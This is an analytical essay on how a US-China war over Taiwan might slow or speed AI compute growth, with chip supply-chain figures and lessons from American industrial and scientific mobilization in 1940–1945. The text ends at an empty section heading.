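# How a great-power war could change AI compute growth and AI timelines

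## What AI progress depends on and how war could change it

A great-power war is sustained fighting between states with the strongest militaries, today chiefly the United States and China. Historians usually count the Korean War of 1950–1953, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, as the last one. A new one would directly affect artificial intelligence because the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier AI, run on specialized chips. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of those chips. China claims the island, and the United States has armed it for decades.

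Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, called AI timelines, rarely account for a great-power war, and people who do consider one disagree about whether it would slow AI down or speed it up. Some expect war to halt AI progress, or at least set it back, by cutting off the supply of chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a conflict over Taiwan would "almost certainly slow down progress in AI". Others expect war to speed AI up because governments spend more and act more urgently in wartime. Their usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American crash program that built the atomic bomb. The LessWrong essay allows that leaders who came to see AI as decisive during a war might start similar secret projects, but it expects attacks on chip factories and data centers as well.

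### Compute, research labor and algorithms

Frontier AI progress depends on compute, research labor and better algorithms. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run their models. Training means processing enormous amounts of data on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes additional chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months.

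Research labor is the work of choosing experiments, writing the code for them and interpreting the results. People did all of it until recently, but AI agents now do a growing share. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month as of October 2026. Those agents also run on chips, so a lab that lost compute would lose some of its research labor too.

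Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns and answers, and better algorithms get more ability out of the same chips. The clearest recent example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for success. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. It is less certain how much of the speed-up comes from the new method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on that index to April 2024, some months before the first public release of a reasoning model. It also finds a similar but smaller acceleration in October 2024 on a separate measure, the length of task that AI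 can complete.

Better algorithms also depend on hardware, because researchers find them mostly by running experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A war that took chips away would therefore slow all three inputs, though not equally.

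### The stock of chips and the yearly additions

The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given moment, and additions are the new chips that arrive each year. Epoch AI measures both in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit misses some improvements, such as faster memory. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, compute capacity grew 2.6× in a year while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6×.

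According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The stock tripled during 2025, with 2.7 times as much added as in 2024. More recent data show that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× per year, which means it doubles every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly 6× per year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

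Training compute has thus grown faster than the world's supply of chips, partly because developers have lengthened training runs by about 1.4× per year. Epoch AI expects this to stop being worthwhile at around nine months per run, a length that current trends reach in about 2027. The leading labs have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, for example, quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. Once runs stop getting longer and the labs' share stops rising, frontier training compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. The peacetime trend used as a baseline for measuring a war's damage is therefore likely to slow within a few years.

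A cut in the supply of new chips would slow the growth of compute but leave the installed stock in place. Suppose that deliveries stopped for a year in which the stock would otherwise have tripled, and that no installed chips failed or were attacked. The world would end the year with as much compute as it started with, a third of what it would otherwise have had. This is an illustrative estimate that depends on those three assumptions. Existing models would keep running and training would continue, but effective compute would grow only through better algorithms and better use of the installed chips. Older chips lose their value for frontier training slowly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the release of the last frontier model trained on it.

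### How an AI accelerator gets made

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Their production starts with design, which American companies dominate. Nvidia's chips alone supply about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google, Amazon and AMD are also American. The main Chinese designer is Huawei. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* puts the design time for a cutting-edge chip at a year or longer. The finished design is a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout.

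The designer sends the files to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, although it is investing in fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines.

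Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung lead the market, and the American company Micron is the third large supplier. HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator, and Epoch AI judges that it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Suppliers ship the memory to Taiwan, where TSMC joins it with the processor to make a finished accelerator, a step called advanced packaging.

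In server assembly, workers mount accelerators in racks with the other hardware they need to run: ordinary processors, network equipment, cooling and power supplies. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta lead this business, but they have plants in several countries, including Mexico and the United States, so assembly is less concentrated in Taiwan than chip fabrication is.

The racks go into data centers, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China. A data center that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

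Electricity is the last step, and China generates far more of it than any other country. JPMorganChase lists the country's vast energy infrastructure among its strengths in the AI race. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide power draw of AI compute at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York State. But a data center needs power at its own location, so China's surplus can't supply one in Tennessee.

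Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* begins its list of AI inputs with raw materials, intermediate components and energy, and warns that the usual emphasis makes the United States look stronger than it is. That approach seems right for wartime, because output grows only as fast as the slowest step allows and an enemy could halt production by stopping any one step.

### Cutting off, redirecting, expanding

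War can destroy an input or cut off access to it, redirect existing capacity to a new use, or expand capacity. Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in 1942 cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. That same year, American car makers switched from civilian cars to tanks and aircraft engines. To replace the lost rubber, the US government paid for a synthetic rubber industry that had barely existed before the war.

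Each of these affects AI on a different timescale. Bombing fabs or blocking ports stops the supply of new chips but leaves existing ones intact, while an attack on data centers or the power grid directly reduces the compute already available. Redirecting existing compute can increase the amount available for one purpose without any new chips. Companies already do this commercially. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models.

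Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much compute redirection could add. In December 2025, the five best-supplied frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates, out of 12 to 16 million running worldwide. Giving them every other AI chip in the world would have produced a one-time increase in their compute, to 2 to 2.6 times its previous level. OpenAI's compute had been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate the same increase would take six to eight months. This is an upper limit because it includes chips in China and chips that other businesses would give up only under compulsion.

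Expansion is harder, and this is the main difficulty for the view that war speeds up AI. It is not obvious that the industry lacks money. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and the heads of most large AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get. Extra government spending would mostly raise prices until new fabs and memory plants opened. Unlike a private buyer, however, a government could order suppliers to divert production from other customers. The companies that make memory for accelerators also make it for phones, cars and game consoles.

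### Which wars

*Alternative Futures Following a Great Power War* (Priebe, Frederick and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, counts a conflict between states as a war once it passes 1,000 battle deaths. It defines a great power as a state that is among the most capable militarily and economically and that others widely see that way. A war's effect on AI progress depends less on the number of deaths than on how long it stops shipments of parts, fuel and finished chips.

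In a short clash, ships and aircraft exchange fire for days or weeks, and the fighting ends before buyers use up the chips already on their way. If China instead blockaded Taiwan, the fabs could be undamaged but unable to import fuel or ship their products. A blockade might kill too few people to meet RAND's threshold yet do most of the harm to chip supply that an invasion would. A long conventional war brings months or years of missile strikes and broken trade, and both sides mobilize, with their governments shifting industry, labor and money to the war. In a nuclear war, the two sides would go on to destroy each other's cities and forces.

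Nobody can predict how long a conventional war would last. Priebe and colleagues looked at ten great-power wars since 1815 and found that leaders had misjudged something important before every one. The European powers of 1914 expected the war to be over by Christmas, while Austrian and French planners of the 1860s expected a long struggle with Prussia, which then won in about six weeks. RAND's own four scenarios last three to eight months, but other analysts think a US-China war could run much longer. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, argues that each side can hurt the other badly but neither has the means to strike a decisive blow. RAND's *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* examines nine scenarios for open-ended fighting, and Greitens (2025) lists ways a conflict could become protracted. *War with China*, by Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola, argues that in a long and severe war,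 economic and political strain could decide the outcome, and the loss of seaborne energy would hurt China especially.

These scenarios are imagined wars, not forecasts, and they support only a wide range of estimates. The width of that range matters a great deal for compute. Under the same assumptions as before, a four-month stop in chip deliveries would leave the world with about 70% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and a three-year stop would leave it with about 4%. The 4% figure surely overstates the loss, since few people expect the stock of compute to keep tripling each year for three more years, but a long interruption would still leave the world with far less of that compute than a short one.

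The next sections deal mainly with the blockade and the long conventional war, because a short clash would leave most of the supply chain intact and a large nuclear exchange would end most AI development. A war could also fall between these categories. In two of RAND's four scenarios, a combatant detonates at least one smaller nuclear weapon, but the war stops short of a general nuclear exchange.

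## How fast American factories converted to war production, 1940–1945

The American mobilization of 1940–1945 is the usual model for what a government can get industry to produce in wartime. It is also unusually well documented. The armed services counted deliveries every month, so we can check how fast output grew and when it stopped growing.

### Aircraft, ships and rubber

In May 1940, as German armies overran France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build that many, according to Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023). The United States built almost twice that number in 1944 alone. The aircraft totals below come from the official tables in the Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*. The rubber totals come from the Polymer Science Learning Center and cover GR-S,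 the main synthetic rubber of the war.

| Year | Military aircraft | Growth on year before | GR-S rubber (tons) | Growth on year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 6,028 | | | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2× | | |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5× | 3,721 | |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8× | 182,259 | 49× |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1× | 670,268 | 3.7× |

Aircraft output rose 15.8-fold in four years, or about one doubling a year. Growth slowed steeply over that period, from a pace that would double output every seven months in 1940–41 to one that would take fourteen months in 1942–43, and it had almost stopped by 1944. Monthly output peaked in March 1944 at 9,086 aircraft. Despite the rapid early growth, industry delivered about 80% of the planes Roosevelt asked for in 1942, once the country was at war. The 1942 government pamphlet *Conversion* gives his target for that year as 60,000.

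A count of aircraft understates the growth, because almost half of the planes built in 1941 were trainers and many of the later ones were four-engined bombers. *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944), a report for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives output by weight instead. Plants delivered 3.4 million pounds of airframes and spare parts in January 1941 and 102 million in May 1944, a 30-fold increase, or a doubling every eight months.

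By Levenson's figures, the number of airframe workers, including subcontractors' staff, grew by a factor of 6.6 over the same period, and the weight delivered per worker grew by a factor of 4.6. Hiring therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Part of the gain per worker is probably an artifact, because in early 1941 plants were hiring people to build aircraft they would deliver months later, which made output per worker look lower than it was.

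Shipyards increased output largely by building each ship faster. Liberty ships were standardized cargo vessels that the government ordered by the hundred. The first batch took about 250 days each, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2021), and by the middle of the war the average had fallen to 42 days, according to Maritime Reporter (2014). If that took two years, building time halved about every nine months. Labor productivity improved more slowly. It rose 40% a year, according to course notes from the University of Houston, doubling about every two years. Records from Calship, one of the largest yards, indicate that most of this improvement came from extra equipment, new methods and lower quality, including a higher risk of cracked hulls, rather than from practice, which economists had long credited.

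Imports of natural rubber had almost stopped by April 1942. In *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, the economic historian Alexander Field calls rubber the one strategic material with effectively no domestic source. Americans used about 600,000 tons a year in peacetime, according to Wilson's *The Present Status of Our Rubber Supply*. The 1942 and 1943 figures for GR-S, a synthetic rubber, imply that output doubled every two months, but only because it began near zero. The time it took to replace the imports is more informative. Synthetic output did not pass peacetime consumption until 1944, about two years after imports nearly stopped.

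The United States built its wartime synthetic rubber industry only with a good deal of help. It didn't have to invent the material, because scientists at the German company I.G. Farben had developed it in the late 1920s and Standard Oil of New Jersey held a license, as Rockoff (2025) notes in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*. The government took control of around 51 plants, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). The country also entered the war with a rubber stockpile of less than a year's supply. To make it last, the government's Rubber Survey Committee called for nationwide gasoline rationing, a 35-mile-per-hour speed limit and a cut in average driving to 5,000 miles per car.

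### The car industry in 1942

The government froze car sales on January 1, 1942, and on January 20 the new War Production Board ordered factories to stop making passenger cars and light trucks. The factories finished their last ones in February, and according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War* they made no more until October 1945.

Before 1941 Ford already had a government contract for 4,000 aircraft engines, Don Sherman wrote in a Michigan local paper. In January 1942 the car industry delivered at least $150 million of war goods, an annual rate of more than 40% of its best peacetime year. By June it was working three shifts a day on $14 billion of war orders, the magazine Time reported. August deliveries reached $450 million, according to Time's *Near the Top*, almost three times the January figure. In September the industry employed about 570,000 people on war work, compared with a 1941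 peak of 514,360. In October deliveries ran at $6.3 billion a year, which *1942 automobile industry* (2013) puts at more than 50% above the civilian record.

The auto industry's war deliveries doubled about every four and a half months between January and August. Eight months after the industry built its last civilian car, the dollar value of its output was higher than it had ever been in peacetime. Dollar values somewhat overstate the increase, because the government was the only buyer and prices weren't set in a competitive market. But the workforce was larger and worked longer hours, so output very likely rose in real terms too.

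The conversion went fastest where the new product resembled the old one. Aircraft engines were harder to make than car engines. In *Conversion for War*, Geschelin (1942) counted 93 operations for the connecting rod of an Allison aircraft engine and 25 for a Cadillac's. Still, both kinds of engine had to be precisely machined in large numbers, and car plants converted with virtually no new machine tools. By the time employment in aircraft engine plants peaked in early 1944, car companies managed half of the workers. Complete aircraft needed a different kind of plant. Levenson explains that an engine plant was essentially a giant machine shop, whereas an airframe plant needed high ceilings and wide bays.

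### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, shows how long a new factory took to start producing. In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, sketched a mile-long building to produce a bomber an hour. Workers began clearing the site on March 28. Parts of the plant were running by September 1941, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. But the first completed B-24 did not leave the factory until September 1942, according to Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987).

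Ford delivered only 24 bombers from the plant that year. The plant was short of workers, partly because planners had assumed that people would commute to its rural site. The Army also issued eight sets of design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*, and later changes sometimes stopped production. Deliveries rose to 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. The plant reached a rate of one bomber an hour that year, but averaged about eleven a day over the whole year. It therefore reached full output about three years after work on the site began.

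While Ford's Willow Run plant was still building up production, most of the increase in B-24 output came from the existing factory in San Diego. Consolidated, which had designed the plane, delivered 169 from there in 1941, 1,123 in 1942 and 2,345 in 1943. Willow Run did not overtake San Diego until 1944, the year American aircraft production peaked. This suggests that a government that needs more output within two years will get most of it from plants that already make the product.

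### How the War Production Board steered materials

Conversion on this scale required the government to decide who got steel, copper and aluminum. At first it relied on priority ratings, which determined whose order a supplier had to fill first. The rated orders of today's Defense Production Act work on the same principle. The ratings did not limit how much their holders could order in total. If a mill could roll 100 tons of steel and had top-rated orders for 130, some top-rated customers would go short and everyone else would get nothing, including perhaps a maker of bolts needed to finish tanks. Each military buyer therefore had reason to demand the highest rating for everything, and officials had to create new grades above the old top grade.

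Time reported that in 1942 the Board still did not know what had become of the scarce materials for which it had issued priorities. Its first remedy was the Production Requirements Plan, under which it asked each manufacturer to list on one large form what it had used in the past quarter and what it needed in the next. This gave the Board better information but left it dealing with thousands of separate companies. Over the summer and fall, production lines in scores of plants, perhaps hundreds, shut down briefly because materials had stopped arriving.

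The War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942 and put it fully into effect in July 1943. The Army, the Navy and a few other agencies each told the Board how much steel, copper and aluminum their programs needed, and the Board cut programs until the claims matched expected production. Each agency then divided its share among its main contractors, who passed portions on to their own suppliers. Because almost every weapon contained at least one of the three metals, controlling them was enough to control most of war production. A government trying to direct AI chip production could allocate high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging in the same way.

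By the time the better control system was in place in July 1943, monthly aircraft output had already reached about 80% of its eventual peak, so most of the growth happened under the earlier controls, which worked badly.

Banning competing uses worked much faster. On April 9, 1942, the Board issued Conservation Order L-41, which took effect the same day and barred anyone from starting nonessential construction without permission. *Halt Called on Non-Essential Construction* (1942), a trade magazine's copy of the announcement, attributes the order to a shortage of materials. Small jobs needed no permission. The limits over twelve months were $500 for housing, $1,000 for farm buildings and $5,000 for commercial buildings, according to *WPB Issues Interpretations of Construction Control Order*.

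The previous rule had only denied builders priority help in getting materials. *National Lumber Manufacturers Association Offers Sidelights on New Building Limitation Order* explained that builders who could manage without that help were free to continue. L-41 closed that gap by also barring suppliers from selling or delivering materials for unauthorized projects. The Board tightened the order again that September. Such an order can free steel, equipment and electricians within weeks, though it creates no new capacity.

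### Did mobilization make factories more productive?

Economic historians disagree about whether the war made American factories more productive or only bigger. This matters for AI because chip makers can't build new fabs quickly, so in a short war they would have to get more output from their existing ones.

Ilzetzki uses monthly reports that aircraft makers filed with the Army Air Forces, covering 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. Plants recorded how many hours of work had gone into the last plane they delivered each month. These data make it possible to compare physical output with the labor and capital used to produce it, without relying on wartime prices. But officials sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver, so large orders may not have caused the rise in productivity at the plants that received them.

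To get around this, Ilzetzki uses the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft as a stand-in for demand. When the military wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, it was usually because of the course of the war, not the efficiency of a particular bomber factory. Using this method, Ilzetzki estimates that 1% more demand raised productivity in the average plant by about a third of a percent. If the same ratio held for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by about a quarter. The estimate would be misleading if something else had improved all bomber plants at once, such as a technique that spread among them.

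The effect was larger in plants that were already busy. In the year after an increase in demand, productivity grew 60% to 100% more in plants that had used their workers and equipment most heavily at the start of the war than in others. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity." Busy plants switched from custom building to production lines, sent work to outside suppliers and did more to keep absenteeism down. They did so even though most contracts reimbursed their costs and added a fixed fee, which gave them little reason to economize.

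Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, looks at all of manufacturing and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Field compares 1941 with 1948, when the economy was mostly at peace, to avoid using wartime prices. The calculation weights labor at 70% and capital at 30% and includes government-funded plants. Total factor productivity, the output from a given combination of labor and capital, fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941. For the war years, Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates a fall of 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, which would leave productivity almost a fifth lower. Field regards these yearly estimates as less certain. The estimate of capital is also open to argument, but labor productivity, which doesn't depend on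 it, hardly grew between 1941 and 1948 either.

Field mainly blames the change of products. A factory that switches products loses output during the changeover and starts again with inexperienced workers. Rockoff finds this argument persuasive and repeats Field's example of Ford, whose output fell from 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927 when it switched from the Model T to the Model A. In wartime, shortages, hoarding and stoppages added to the losses.

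Both findings can be true, because a production line can improve every month while the industry as a whole becomes less productive. Field gives the example of a bomber plant that switches from the B-24 to the larger B-29. Costs fall steadily during both production runs but jump at the changeover. Whether productivity rose overall depends on whether one B-29, at about three times the price, was worth three B-24s, and there was no market to establish their relative value. Levenson's data show a similar pattern in the aircraft industry. The weight of aircraft delivered per worker doubled between early 1941 and the summer of 1942, then stopped rising until the following spring, as the program moved toward heavier planes.

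Field's explanation seems to fit the first year of a mobilization better, while Ilzetzki's seems to fit the period after a plant has settled on a product. For AI chips, this favors running existing accelerator lines harder over converting lines that make something else. The gains would probably be smaller than in aircraft, because aircraft makers in 1940 were still building planes almost by hand, while leading chip makers have spent decades refining automated mass production.

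### Wartime growth and AI's peacetime growth

The AI figures in the next table come from Epoch AI. The wartime doubling times are estimates that assume steady growth between the first and last dates.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War deliveries by car makers, in dollars | January–August 1942 | 4½ months |
| Synthetic rubber | 1943–1944 | 6 months |
| Airframes, by weight | January 1941–May 1944 | 8 months |
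| Liberty ship building time (halving) | 1941–1943 | 9 months |
| Military aircraft, by number | 1940–1944 | 12 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | recent trend | 9 months |

AI compute already grows in peacetime about as fast as American aircraft output grew under full mobilization. In 1941, the best year of the war program, aircraft output grew 3.2 times. The computing power added to the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.7 times in 2025, with no government directing it. This weakens the common expectation that a wartime crash program would produce a sudden jump in compute, because AI's normal growth already matches much of the increase that mobilization brought to aircraft.

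The comparison is inexact because growth in computing power includes better chips, while a count of aircraft treats a B-29 bomber the same as a training plane. Aircraft purchases also took up a far smaller share of the economy in 1940 than they could have. Ilzetzki notes that they peaked at 10% of prewar GDP. AI investment is still around 1% of world output, so a determined government could spend more if suppliers had more to sell.

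The American economy had slack in 1940. Unemployment was 10.9% that May, and 4.2 million people were still out of work in January 1942, according to the Office for Emergency Management's bulletin *Victory* (1942). Researchers disagree about how much of the growth in war production this slack explains. Ilzetzki describes the economy as close to full employment by Pearl Harbor. Field answers that mobilization had barely begun by then, with about 5% of the war's defense spending done and only one in twelve of its aircraft built. Monthly aircraft output grew by a further factor of 3.6 between December 1941 and December 1943, by which time little slack was left. That growth relied on workers who came from civilian industries or had not held jobs before. Women made up about 5% of the workforce in airframe plants in January 1942 and 40% by August 1944.

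Aircraft factories could quickly train new workers to rivet a fuselage, but a chip maker could not expand that way because its output is limited by specialized equipment such as ASML's lithography machines. The nearest wartime equivalent was the shortage of machine tools, which were practically the only goods the government was already rationing before Pearl Harbor.

American industry in the 1940s also drew nearly all of its materials from its own territory, with rubber the main exception. AI chips are like rubber in this respect, and losing Taiwan's fabs or Korean memory would put the United States in about the same position as it was in with rubber in April 1942. Replacing the rubber took two years, even with a proven recipe. Replacing TSMC's most advanced fabs would probably take longer, because the company's engineers and suppliers hold the necessary knowledge, and a license could not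 transfer it quickly.

American factories were also safe from attack. In 1940, when about 95% of airframe workers were in plants on the two coasts, officials worried about carrier raids. New inland plants had cut that share to 61% by 1943. The raids never came, and enemy action did almost no damage to the mainland United States during the war. Taiwan's fabs, by contrast, are within range of Chinese missiles. The Willow Run schedule suggests that even an all-out program to build substitutes elsewhere would deliver little in its first year and a half.

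## How wars have moved scientists, and what that implies for AI researchers

The United States moved its scientists to war work sooner than it converted its factories. In June 1940, eighteen months before Pearl Harbor, a few senior science administrators led by Vannevar Bush asked Roosevelt for a committee that would apply research to military problems, and he created the National Defense Research Committee within weeks. A year later it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also paid for medical research and for turning prototypes into products. By October 1941 its projects had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022).

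### How the United States organized its scientists

The committee began with eight members and no other staff. Even at its peak OSRD had only about 1,500 people, because it paid universities and companies to do the research. In the summer of 1940 the committee surveyed universities for equipment and researchers, then favored those that needed the fewest new people and buildings. Contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing anything. The contracts specified a problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. Several companies refused to sign at first because the government wanted to decide who would own their inventions, so it had to offer them the first right to patents.

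OSRD spent $6.2 million in its first fiscal year, $39.6 million in its second and $142.5 million in its third. Its spending grew more than sixfold and then almost fourfold, faster than aircraft output grew in the same years. By mid-1946 it had spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts.

The largest of these paid for the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed radar that used very short radio waves. British scientists had brought over the key component, a powerful transmitter tube called the cavity magnetron, in September 1940. About 20 scientists started work in November, and on January 4, 1941, their first set picked up echoes from the Boston skyline. In May 1941 the laboratory showed that radar could track a target automatically, but the gun-aiming radar based on this work did not reach combat until early 1944. Researchers had expected to hand working models to manufacturers,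 but they had to teach hundreds of companies how to make the parts.

The Manhattan Project also began as OSRD research. Roosevelt told Bush to proceed in October 1941, and the Army took over the research contracts in May 1943.

| | Radiation Laboratory | Manhattan Project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go-ahead | October 1940 | October 1941 |
| First technical proof | January 1941 (10 weeks) | December 1942 (14 months) |
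| Use in combat | Early 1944 for gun-aiming radar (about 40 months) | August 1945 (46 months) |
| Peak staff | 3,897 in August 1945 | 125,310 in June 1944 |
| Cost | $107 million | $2.2 billion through 1946 |

The Manhattan Project grew extremely fast once the Army started building. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses personnel records to show that it grew from little more than a plan on paper to its peak of 125,310 employees in 22 months. Turnover was high, averaging 20% a month among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. Spending rose from $16 million in 1942 to $345 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944, according to figures from the official history that a reader posted below the article.

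Very few of these people were scientists. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand staff at most, a tiny share of the total on Wellerstein's chart. OSRD's fission research had cost $19 million, less than 1% of the project's final cost. Nearly all the rest went to build and run the plants that made uranium and plutonium. The Army couldn't wait to learn which production method would work, so it backed five at once and dropped two of them in 1943. According to the National Park Service, the Oak Ridge site was approved in September 1942, and the first full-scale reactor there started up in November 1943.

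In a crash program for AI, chips and data centers would be the slow, expensive part, as the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants were in the Manhattan Project. A government could reassign researchers early and cheaply, then spend years waiting for the hardware.

The wartime programs also depended on discoveries made before the war. James Conant, one of Bush's deputies, thought that the time for basic research was before a crisis. Penicillin is a good test because OSRD tried to produce it in two ways. Growing it from mold was a known process that needed better engineering, and monthly output rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later. Synthesizing it required first working out the molecule's structure. Nine companies, two universities and a government department tried, and some scientists promised results within months, but none succeeded during the war. If AI follows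 the same pattern, extra effort would help most where developers already know what to do, such as training a larger version of an existing model, and least where they need a new idea.

### Keeping scientists out of the infantry

While OSRD was recruiting young physicists, local draft boards were trying to conscript them. In the spring of 1944, the draft director for Massachusetts demanded fifty men from the Radiation Laboratory. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, complained that nine tenths of his best people's worries were about the draft, and Bush had to intervene to keep the men.

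The Manhattan Project had more power over recruitment. According to the official personnel history by the Manhattan District, the Army unit that ran the project, employment offices sent applicants to the project before offering them other jobs. Secrecy prevented the District from telling draft boards what the men did, so it reviewed each contractor's requests for draft deferments and backed only those it found justified. It also searched the Army for soldiers with scientific training and had picked out more than 3,600 by August 1945.

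Scientists who were not selected for their expertise often ended up in jobs that made little or no use of it. *Scientists in Uniform, World War II* (Delo 1948) reports a survey that the Army ran with scientific societies. About 69,000 of the societies' members replied, of whom 15,157 had served in uniform. Among those who were drafted, 48% said that the services had made poor use of their technical skills or none, compared with 23% of those who were directly commissioned as officers because of their civilian expertise. When civil and mechanical engineers compared their civilian and military work, 75% rated the use of their skills as excellent in civilian jobs and 34% in uniform. These are the scientists' own judgments, and the services probably gave direct commissions to the people whose skills they most wanted. Even so, the two-to-one difference between draftees and directly commissioned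 officers suggests that how a scientist entered the services mattered a good deal.

Delo mainly blames the lack of a special draft procedure for scientists. In the 1948 draft law, Congress called for the fullest possible use of scientific manpower. But in September 1950, with the Korean War under way and the draft taking 50,000 men a month, the government had still not issued specific rules on occupational deferments, according to Physics Today's *Physicists and Military Mobilization* (1950).

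### Projects that war stalled

The Soviet Union had strong nuclear physicists and a government commission on uranium before Germany invaded in June 1941. The invasion stopped the work almost at once. Institutes evacuated from Leningrad, and Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb program, switched to protecting ships from magnetic mines. The government ordered a restart in September 1942, after spies had reported on British plans and the physicist Georgy Flerov had written to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission. The restarted project was small and short of uranium. A full crash program began only after Hiroshima and produced a test four years later, in August 1949. Wellerstein cites estimates that the program used about 600,000 people, so the Soviet Union needed about as much time and labor as the United States, despite having stolen part of the design.

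Germany started its fission project in 1939, ahead of the United States. In the winter of 1941–42 the army reviewed the work, concluded that it would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and handed it to civilian research bodies. At its height the project had about 70 scientists, many of them part-time. Its reactor never achieved a chain reaction. Historians disagree about how much scientific mistakes, such as the decision against graphite as a reactor material, contributed to this failure. Allied attacks on the supply of heavy water in Norway also hurt the project, but they began a year after the army had handed it over.

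American officials looked at similar evidence in the same months and made the opposite choice. They expected a long war, feared that Germany was ahead, and had money and factories safe from bombing.

Konrad Zuse, an engineer in Berlin, finished the Z3, the first working programmable computer, in May 1941. He built it from telephone relays, and an aviation research institute paid part of the cost. The army had drafted Zuse in 1939 and released him after about six months to work for an aircraft maker. His colleague Helmut Schreyer proposed a much faster machine with about 2,000 vacuum tubes, which would take two years to build. By Zuse's account, officials replied that Germany would have won the war by then. Bombs destroyed the Z3 in December 1943. The US Army had already begun to pay for ENIAC, an electronic computer with about 18,000 tubes. The Army kept funding ENIAC, though it was not ready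 until after the fighting ended.

Enemy action was decisive only in the Soviet case. In both German cases, the project lost its chance because officials expected a short war, but the war lasted more than three years after the army's review. If leaders expected a war over Taiwan to last four months, they would have little reason to start a data center that takes two years to build, or even a training run that takes nine months. They would more likely ask AI companies to adapt existing models. A program to build much stronger AI becomes likely when leaders expect a long war or fear that the enemy has such a program.

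### What wartime research did to science afterwards

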